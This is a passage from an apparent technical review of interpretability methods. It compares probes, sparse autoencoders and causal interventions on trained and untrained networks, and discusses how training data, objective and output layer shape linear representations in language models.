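| 3D Shapes | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 | 8.7 / 3.8 |
| MPI3D | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 19.8 / 3.1 |

The last column is the participation ratio, (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²). It is 1 if the vectors vary along a single direction and equals the number of components if they all have the same variance.

In these simple scenes, position, size and colour determine much of the image. The raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84 in 3D Shapes, compared with 0.17 in SVG-World. An untrained network that stays close to its input keeps this structure. Dividing by the ceiling puts the pretrained network ahead on MPI3D but not on the other two sets.

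The result also depends on how the researcher codes the properties. On 3D Shapes, the difference in reverse R² between the pretrained and untrained DINOv3 was −0.56 when Kutluozen and colleagues coded colours as angles and left out the object's shape. It was +0.08 when they coded every property as a number on a scale, and −0.09 when they coded colours as angles and added a separate indicator for each shape. The difference kept the same sign under all three codings for four of six pairs of transformer and benchmark.

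Studies of language models could have the same problem if all their sentences come from one template. When the sentences differ only in number and tense, these two properties produce most of the variance in any network's vectors, trained or not. A varied set of texts makes a high reverse R² harder to reach without training. Kutluozen and colleagues tested only vision models and leave language models to future work. They suggest starting with published probes, such as those for Othello boards and place coordinates.

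### How the measures relate to parallel difference vectors

None of the three measures is a direct test of whether difference vectors are parallel, but simple algebra connects them. Take a concept c and a second concept s, each equal to 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. We can write the mean vector of each combination as

m + s·t + c·u + c·s·v.

The difference vector for c is 2(u + v) when s is 1 and 2(u − v) when s is −1. Both settings share u, while the sign of v changes with s. Reverse R² for c is the squared length of u divided by the total variance. If u and v are perpendicular, the cosine between the two difference vectors is (|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²).

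| Squared length of u | Squared length of v | All other variance | Cosine between difference vectors | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The concept in the second row has perfectly parallel difference vectors, but its reverse R² is near zero because the concept accounts for little of the variance. In the third row, the difference vectors are perpendicular, but reverse R² is 0.5. The eight random vectors from the earlier example, which allowed a perfect probe without a shared direction, would still have a reverse R² of about 3/7 for their three concepts.

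A very high reverse R² implies that the difference vectors are nearly parallel. If reverse R² for the concept is R, their cosine is at least 2R − 1, so a value of 0.9 guarantees a cosine of 0.8 or more. Low values such as 0.18 don't guarantee that the vectors are even roughly parallel.

Of the three measures, transfer is the closest to what the log-odds explanation predicts. If a researcher fits the probe where s is 1 and the other variation is the same in all directions, the probe points along u + v. Where s is −1, its score for a vector is c(|u|² − |v|²), apart from noise. This score has the right sign if the shared part, u, is larger than the part that differs, v, and it is zero in the third row of the table. In the second row, the probe can still work if it has enough examples to find a direction in which the other variation is small relative to the concept.

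Transfer is also preferable because, as Xiong points out, different sets of vectors can give the same next-token probabilities. If the vectors of network A were context embeddings, dividing their second coordinate by 9 and multiplying the second coordinate of every unembedding by 9 would leave all outputs unchanged. Reverse R² would rise from 0.1 to 0.9, but the transfer score of a least-squares probe with no penalty and enough data would stay the same, because the probe makes the same predictions before and after the change.

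Reverse R² is still the better measure for testing whether a network organises its vectors mainly along a property's direction. The log-odds explanation implies nothing about how much of the variance a concept should account for. The clearest way to test that explanation is to measure the cosines directly at the final vector, and to fit a probe for one concept while holding the other concepts fixed, then change those other concepts.

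The new condition has to differ substantially from those used to train the probe. Kutluozen and colleagues also held out half the combinations of two properties in the benchmark images, in a checkerboard pattern. This had almost no effect on the results for either network. On dSprites, for example, the forward R² of DINOv3 stayed at 0.42 when pretrained and at about 0.17 when untrained. In a checkerboard, every missing combination is next to ones in the probe's training data, so a smooth function can interpolate between them without a shared direction.

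For text, the words must change too. Otherwise a probe could succeed under the new condition by relying on memorised words, which would look like a shared direction.

### Properties that score low although they are there

Reverse R² and spectral concentration can both miss a property that the network represents faithfully. Language models may represent many more concepts than they have coordinates, with only a few active at a time, and each concept would then account for little of the variance. For a single concept, reverse R² cannot exceed the largest principal component's share of the variance.

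Curved representations are another case. Suppose a property is an angle θ between −π and π, and the network places it on a circle at (cos θ, sin θ). The angle and the vector determine each other, but predicting the vector linearly from θ gives a reverse R² of only 0.30, and the forward probe reaches 0.61. If the researcher codes the property as (cos θ, sin θ) instead of θ, both scores are 1.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore expect a high score from any network whose vectors are mostly a linear function of the chosen properties, but they do not treat a high score as proof that a network is of this kind. A low score rules out only this kind of network. The network may still have learned a concept along a direction of low variance, and parallel difference vectors require only such a direction.

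### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they do not necessarily avoid these problems. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each internal vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then look for what the texts that activate a direction have in common. Finding a recognisable concept this way does not by itself show that the model learned it.

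Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- The trained model.
- The model at step 0, before any training.
- A model with all weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
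- The same, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings left in place.
- A control with trained weights in which every occurrence of a token received a new random input vector.

They sampled 100 directions from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each direction from examples of text that activated it. The model then used only this description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the direction.

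The descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, and much worse for the control. The control kept everything from training except a fixed vector for each token. The random models had no trained layers, but a token such as "keys" always started from the same vector. So a consistent vector for each token seems to be enough to get a good score on this test.

The entropy of each direction's activation over the vocabulary did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated it as the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of the direction's activation. It is 0 bits for a direction that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. For example, one direction at layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter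 model responded to "trainers" whether the word meant coaches, medical simulators or shoes.

High entropy alone is not evidence of learning, since the control had it at every layer. The trained model differed from the control in having a group of directions that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. This fits the probing results from untrained networks, where recognising a word is easy but treating different words alike is hard.

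Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and in another they fixed the weights that decide when each direction is active. In a third, the directions could move, but only while their cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Such partly random autoencoders came close to fully trained ones:

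| Test | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few directions | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to adapt. These results are not evidence about untrained language models, but they do show that an autoencoder can score well without finding the directions the model uses. On artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions.

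### Interventions with a flexible map

Interventions can also be fitted to random networks. In a test of causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be using. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The relevant part may not correspond to individual coordinates, so an invertible function called an alignment map converts the vectors to new coordinates before the copying, and its inverse converts the result back. Gradient descent fits the map so that the predictions hold as often as possible.

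Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be any invertible function, because any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs have different vectors at every layer, that every possible output can be produced from some vector at each layer, and that the network has enough units to match the steps of the algorithm.

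The theorem does not cover untrained networks that fail the task, as they usually do, but the experiments by Sutter and colleagues include them. The experiments used sentences in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the same order both times and uses the result to pick the recipient.

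With a non-linear map, interventions on randomly initialised Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters had the predicted effect 100% of the time, even though these models cannot do the task at all. The map had evidently learned to do the task itself during two passes over a million training interventions. On a simpler task, judging whether pairs of inputs are equal, interventions with non-linear maps on small random networks had the predicted effect over 80% of the time.

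Two changes restored the difference between trained and untrained networks. The first was to allow only linear maps, which in this study means rotations and reflections. On Pythia-410M, the accuracy of these maps roughly followed the model's own ability during training and came close to 100% only at the end. The second was to fit the map on one set of names and test it on another. Sutter and colleagues then found no working map for the untrained Pythia-410M, even among the non-linear ones. For the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one reasonably well.

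The original test sentences were also new, but their names had appeared in the map's training data. The map for the random network could therefore rely on those names, much as a probe can rely on memorised words. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that they too had learned part of it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why a method can explain a random network. The main problem for probes and sparse autoencoders is underspecification, where many different explanations fit the same data. Allowing fewer kinds of explanation addresses this. Causal methods suffer mainly from overdetermination, where several mechanisms in the network could each produce the behaviour, and the remedy is to use more targeted interventions. The Pythia results fit underspecification better, although the method is causal. An untrained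 model has no mechanism for naming the recipient, let alone several, and restricting the map to linear functions was enough to reveal the difference between the trained and untrained models.

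## Experiments that change the training or the output layer

A gap in probe accuracy between a trained and an untrained network reflects the text, the objective, the optimiser and the linear output layer all together. Griffiths and Musolesi rescale the gap by dividing it by the gain from fine-tuning the whole network on the task:

(pretrained − random) / (fully fine-tuned − random).

A value of 1 would mean that the frozen pretrained layers do as well as fine-tuned ones, but it wouldn't show which part of pretraining was responsible.

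Finding the responsible part takes several networks that differ in only one respect. Suppose a probe had these accuracies:

| Network | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.70 |
| Trained normally | 0.90 |
| Trained with a non-linear output layer | 0.89 |
| Trained on shuffled text | 0.75 |

The linear output layer would then account for about 0.01 of the 0.20 gap, and word order for about 0.15. The contributions need not add up to the whole gap, because one part of training may matter only when combined with another.

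In the simulation that varied the optimiser, weight decay raised reverse R² but not forward R². Experiments on transformers have mostly varied the output layer, the objective or the data.

### Replacing the linear output layer

If the output layer is non-linear, the vectors below it can be very different without any change in the output. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) gives an example with two networks that both compute |z| for z between −1 and 1. In one network, the vector below the output layer contains only z, and the output layer computes |z| from it. In the other, the lower layers have already computed max(0, z) and max(0, −z), so the output layer only adds them. For evenly spread values of z, a linear probe for |z| has an R² of 0 on the first network's vectors and 1 on the second's.

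*Why Linear Interpretability Works* tested whether training produces such differences, using division modulo 97. Given two numbers, the network must output a third that equals the first when multiplied by the second, ignoring multiples of 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 97 + 1. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer whose output layer was an MLP (a small network with a hidden layer) instead of a linear layer. They also trained a linear probe on the MLP's input vectors, without letting the probe affect the transformer.

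The MLP got about 95% of the held-out problems right and the linear probe about 20%, compared with 1% for guessing. But with some random seeds, the transformer arranged the numbers around a circle, as transformers often do in modular arithmetic, and the linear probe succeeded too.

An ordinary output layer is a linear classifier for the answer, so the model could not be far more accurate than the best linear probe on its final vector. With an MLP instead, this constraint no longer applied, and training produced linear structure in only some runs.

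The paper presents this as evidence against Jiang and colleagues, who attribute linear structure to learning the right probabilities rather than to any particular architecture. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the log-odds explanation already assumes a linear output layer, in which each logit is a dot product with the final vector. The explanation is independent only of the architecture below that vector. An MLP also normally ends in a linear layer, so the log-odds identity still holds for the MLP's last hidden vector, and the transformer's output is in effect an intermediate layer.

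The researchers probed only one place in the network, but seen this way, the experiment is informative about intermediate layers because it shows that training can leave an answer hard to read linearly one non-linear step before the softmax. The experiment did not include an untrained network, so it does not show how much of the 20% was due to training. A stronger experiment would use text, start the linear and non-linear versions from the same random weights, and probe every layer before and after training.

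### Does a linear readout require linear features?

The main theorem of *Why Linear Interpretability Works* is more ambitious than the experiment. The paper argues that linear structure is a necessary consequence of the transformer's architecture. The theorem is about a property f that has the same value in at least two contexts and that a linear map W, such as the unembedding matrix, makes available. This means that some vector φ satisfies

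φ·Wh(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c,

where h(c) is the network's vector for the context and g assigns a number to each value of the property. If we define w = Wᵀφ, the left side becomes w·h(c). Any two contexts with the same value of f therefore have the same dot product with w, and their vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The paper concludes that the information about f lies in a subspace that is the same for all contexts.

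This proof doesn't assume that the model is trained. An untrained transformer also adds each layer's output to the residual stream, applies the same weights at every position and has a linear output layer. If its unembedding matrix is random and has more tokens than coordinates, every direction w equals Wᵀφ for some φ. The condition on f then just means that a linear probe can read f exactly.

The eight random vectors in 16 dimensions from the earlier example meet this condition however they are labelled, so by the theorem each labelling has an invariant subspace, the line along w. But the difference vectors for "plural" share no common direction. The theorem therefore cannot explain a gap between trained and untrained networks, and it does not imply the parallel difference vectors that the log-odds explanation predicts.

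The paper also applies the theorem to the linear maps that attention uses to move information between positions, which would extend the theorem to intermediate layers. But a linear map can carry information that no linear probe could read. In the agreement example, attention could linearly copy two coordinates to another position, one for whether the subject is plural and one for whether the verb is plural, and a later feed-forward block could detect the error there. A linear probe could not read the error until that block had run.

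The paper's second argument concerns the best possible solution, which training might approach. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 unembeddings, far more than the number of coordinates in each vector, which is often about 4,000. Building the unembeddings from shared directions, such as one for "mammal", would save space and cause little interference if few of these features are active at once. This is a reason shared directions would be useful, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent finds them.

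The paper's tests on language models are more informative about training. One test compared each attention head's output for a class name, such as "France", with its average output for phrases that describe the class without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA-3 8B, the output for the name was more similar to that for its own class's phrases than to those for other classes in 86 to 98% of heads, depending on the dataset. In an untrained network, the figure should be near 50% if the names and phrases share no tokens. The researchers did not run the test on an untrained network, but doing so would test what training adds better than the theorem does.

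Results from image models give reason to doubt that a linear output layer always makes the vectors below it easier to probe. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) describes a network trained to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same photograph. Adding a small non-linear network before the training loss improved linear classification from the layer below it by more than 10% compared with adding nothing, and by 3% compared with adding a linear layer. The paper suggests that the loss causes information to be discarded, and that the added network lets the vectors below keep more of it.

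The two results differ in what the probe had to predict. In modular division, the probe predicted the training target. A linear output layer forces the network to make that target linearly readable from the final vector. In the image experiment, the probe predicted the kind of object shown, which was not the training target. Most properties that researchers probe in language models are also not the training target, which is the next token.

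### Objectives without linguistic meaning

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, kept the architecture and text fixed and changed the task. They trained BERT models on 2.7 billion tokens from books and Wikipedia, with five objectives:

- predict missing words, as BERT normally does
- detect words that have been moved or replaced
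- predict the first character of a missing word
- add up the numerical codes of a missing word's characters and predict the remainder after division by 5
- predict one of five labels assigned at random to each missing word

They then trained probes for nine sentence properties. Here are the accuracies, in percent, for three of the properties and the average over all nine. The untrained scores come from an earlier study of BERT.

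| Training objective | Tense | Number of the subject | Swapped neighbouring words | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 63.8 | 67.4 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| Random labels | 72.1 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
| Character codes | 88.7 | 89.1 | 82.7 | 76.1 |
| First character | 86.0 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| Missing words | 88.5 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 76.4 |
| Moved or replaced words | 87.8 | 88.7 | 91.3 | 78.1 |

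Training on random labels produced half the average gain of training to predict missing words. In a smaller, four-layer model, the two objectives led to almost the same accuracy on tense (85.5% for random labels and 86.4% for missing words). Alajrami and Aletras suggest that models mainly learn which words occur together, whatever the objective. But random labels contain no information about language, so some of the gain may have come from other effects of training. For example, training may have changed the scale of the vectors or made the probed vector contain information from more of the sentence.

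Knowledge of language helps a model do the character-code task, even though the task looks meaningless to a person. The codes for "cat" add up to 312, which leaves a remainder of 2, and those for "dog" add up to 314, which leaves 4. A model that assigns a high probability to "cat" in a sentence about purring can therefore predict the remainder better than one that does not.

But this objective removes the token pairs on which the log-odds explanation relies. The output layer has five classes, so "key" and "keys" have no separate unembeddings. Both words fall into the same class, because the code for "s" is 115, a multiple of 5. Yet probes predict the subject's number slightly more accurately from this model than from the one trained on missing words. Number is still useful for the task, since "is" and "are" fall into different classes. Training evidently doesn't have to align differences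 such as "keys" minus "key" to make number readable.

The probes had a hidden layer, so the results show that information can be read from the representations, not that it is stored linearly. The probes read the vector of a special token that summarises the sentence, at every layer, and the table reports the best layer for each property. All five objectives are classification tasks, so the experiment does not test the effect of the softmax. The results support an explanation based on the text and the need to use context more than one based on the particular words the model has to predict.

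### Text without word order

Changing the training text while keeping the objective gives a more direct estimate of what the data contribute. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained RoBERTa to fill in missing words in different versions of the same books and Wikipedia articles. In one version, they shuffled the words within each sentence. In another, they drew words at random according to their frequency, which also removed information about which words occur together.

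The first three columns show probe accuracy on the final layer. The last shows how often the model itself gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, in sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb:

| Training text | Tense | Number of the subject | Swapped neighbouring words | Correct verb form, no probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 87.8 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
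| Shuffled within sentences | 87.9 | 83.5 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn at random | 68.5 | 71.3 | 57.4 | 65.4 |

The random-word model had the same objective, optimiser, output layer and word frequencies as the others, but these were not enough for high scores on tense and number. Keeping the words of a sentence together raised those scores by 12 to 19 points, and putting them in the right order added almost nothing. Word order did matter for detecting swapped words, as expected.

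The last column tests softmax log-odds, such as those of "are" against "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The model trained on shuffled text chose the right form only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but a probe could read whether the subject was singular or plural almost as well as it could from the normal model. A property can therefore become readable even when the model has not learned the log-odds that grammar requires. Other log-odds could still play a role, because plural words may make other plural words more likely even in shuffled sentences.

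Sinha and colleagues used both linear and non-linear probes to find the word on which another word depends. On the Penn Treebank, linear probes scored 66.5% when the model had been trained on natural text, and 57% when it had been trained on either shuffled or random words. When the shuffling kept sequences of four words intact, the score was again 66.5%. Local word order therefore seems to account for the whole difference.

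Sinha and colleagues used an untrained network only in a comparison where further training changed all its weights, and they did not probe it. The total effect of training is so far unknown, but the differences between the versions show that the text matters and that much of its contribution comes from which words occur together.

### How often the facts appear

Facts differ in how often they appear in the training text, which allows comparisons within a single model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. For each relation, they tried to replace most of the network with one linear function,

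F(s) ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the vector for the subject ("Miles Davis") at an intermediate layer and F(s) is the final vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They did not fit W to labels as a probe would. Instead, they measured how small changes in s change the final vector, and averaged the results over eight examples.

To test the function, they used it to calculate a change to the vector for "Miles Davis" that should make the model predict "guitar". Over many such edits, the success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. The average success rate exceeded 90% for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held at both early and late checkpoints.

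All relations in a model share the same softmax, optimiser and output layer, so these cannot by themselves explain why some relations are linear and others aren't. The difference could come from how often each relation appears in the training data. This is compatible with the log-odds explanation, since a model needs examples to learn the right log-odds. But frequent relations may also differ from rare ones in other ways. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about frequency, because that would require training new models with the frequencies changed.

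The rare relation between a star and its constellation is evidence that correct predictions do not require this kind of linearity. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. On average, a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times.

The study has no untrained baseline, because its earliest checkpoint had already trained on 41 billion tokens. Choosing such a baseline would take care. Merullo and colleagues preferred the editing test to the simpler measure of whether the linear function predicts the same token as the model, because that measure can be high early in training when the model just keeps predicting the same few tokens.

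### Following probes through training

Checkpoints from one training run cannot separate the effect of the objective from those of the data or the optimiser, because all three act at every step. They can show that a property needed no training. In one set of tasks, He and colleagues trained probes to compare two numbers, and the probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the model's first training step. Individual numbers appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could learn a value for each number from its token. A high score at the end of training would therefore not be evidence that the model represents the comparison.

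The order in which properties become readable can also mislead. For the four kinds of sentence pairs that Reblitz-Richardson tested on OLMo-2 1B, the order matched how much the words alone give away:

| Difference between the sentences | Accuracy from word counts alone | Step at which probes averaged 0.70 over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 |
| Positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 |
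| Moral meaning that depends on context | 0.63 | 5,000 |
| Grammatical error | 0.59 | 6,000 |

An early rise may therefore mean that the task is easy rather than that training favours the concept. The test on new kinds of context-dependent pairs avoids much of this problem. Accuracy on it started near chance and reached 0.78 at step 5,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000. Ordinary probes for the same property came to work best at layers 8 to 10 of 16. Training clearly made this property easier for probes to read, but the improvement was largest in layers for which the log-odds explanation makes no prediction.

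Reblitz-Richardson also trained three copies of the model further from the checkpoint at step 1,000, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin's writings. The best probe accuracies were nearly identical, at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.75. The amount of noise the probes could tolerate, adjusted for the scale of the vectors, was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 to 1.87 for the other texts. The difference in noise tolerance between the fables and the repeated statements was only just significant, but it shows how a change in the data could affect the vectors without affecting probe accuracy.

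### A direction for truth

Few experiments connect the training data, the objective and a linear direction in a single mechanism. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) do this for the direction that separates true from false statements. They propose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements, so a model can predict text better by tracking whether the text has been true so far. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict.

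One experiment trained small transformers on sequences of two facts, such as a country and its capital followed by a person and a nationality. With probability ρ, both facts were correct. Otherwise, both answers were random. A model that distinguishes the two cases can lower its loss on the second answer by up to 0.69 when ρ is 0.5, and by about 0.06 when ρ is 0.99 (using natural logarithms).

With ρ = 0.99 and a single layer, the model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not separate true from false sequences until about batch 7,500. Around the same time, the model became less confident about the second answer when the first was false. With ρ = 0.999, the direction separating true from false sequences appeared later. With ρ = 1, the model never saw a false sequence and the direction did not appear, although the architecture, objective and optimiser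 were the same.

The direction arises when the model normalises its vectors to a standard length. Attention adds the subject's vector to the answer's, and training makes the two cancel if they match. In a simplified case with two coordinates, the first is constant and the second is what remains after cancellation:

| Statement | Before normalisation | After dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris (true) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
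| Italy, Rome (true) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| France, Rome (false) | (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Italy, Paris (false) | (1, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

Before normalisation, the true statements lie halfway between the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate them. Afterwards, the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and 0.71 for false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their simplified transformer. In this case normalisation, a non-linear step, creates the linear direction, and the data make it useful. The direction changes how confident the model is in its answer instead of favouring one fixed token over another, so it doesn't fit the pattern of parallel token differences.

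They then followed Pythia-6.9B through its training on ordinary text. Each input contained four factual statements, and the statements before the last were either all true or all false. The probe had to tell which:

| Training step | Last statement completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

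The untrained network did no better than guessing, as expected for facts that the text does not reveal. Memorisation and the probe's score rose together for much of the run, so the two phases were less distinct than in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation creates the direction in Pythia. The information became readable gradually, over many layers, so the full-size model probably computes it in some other way.
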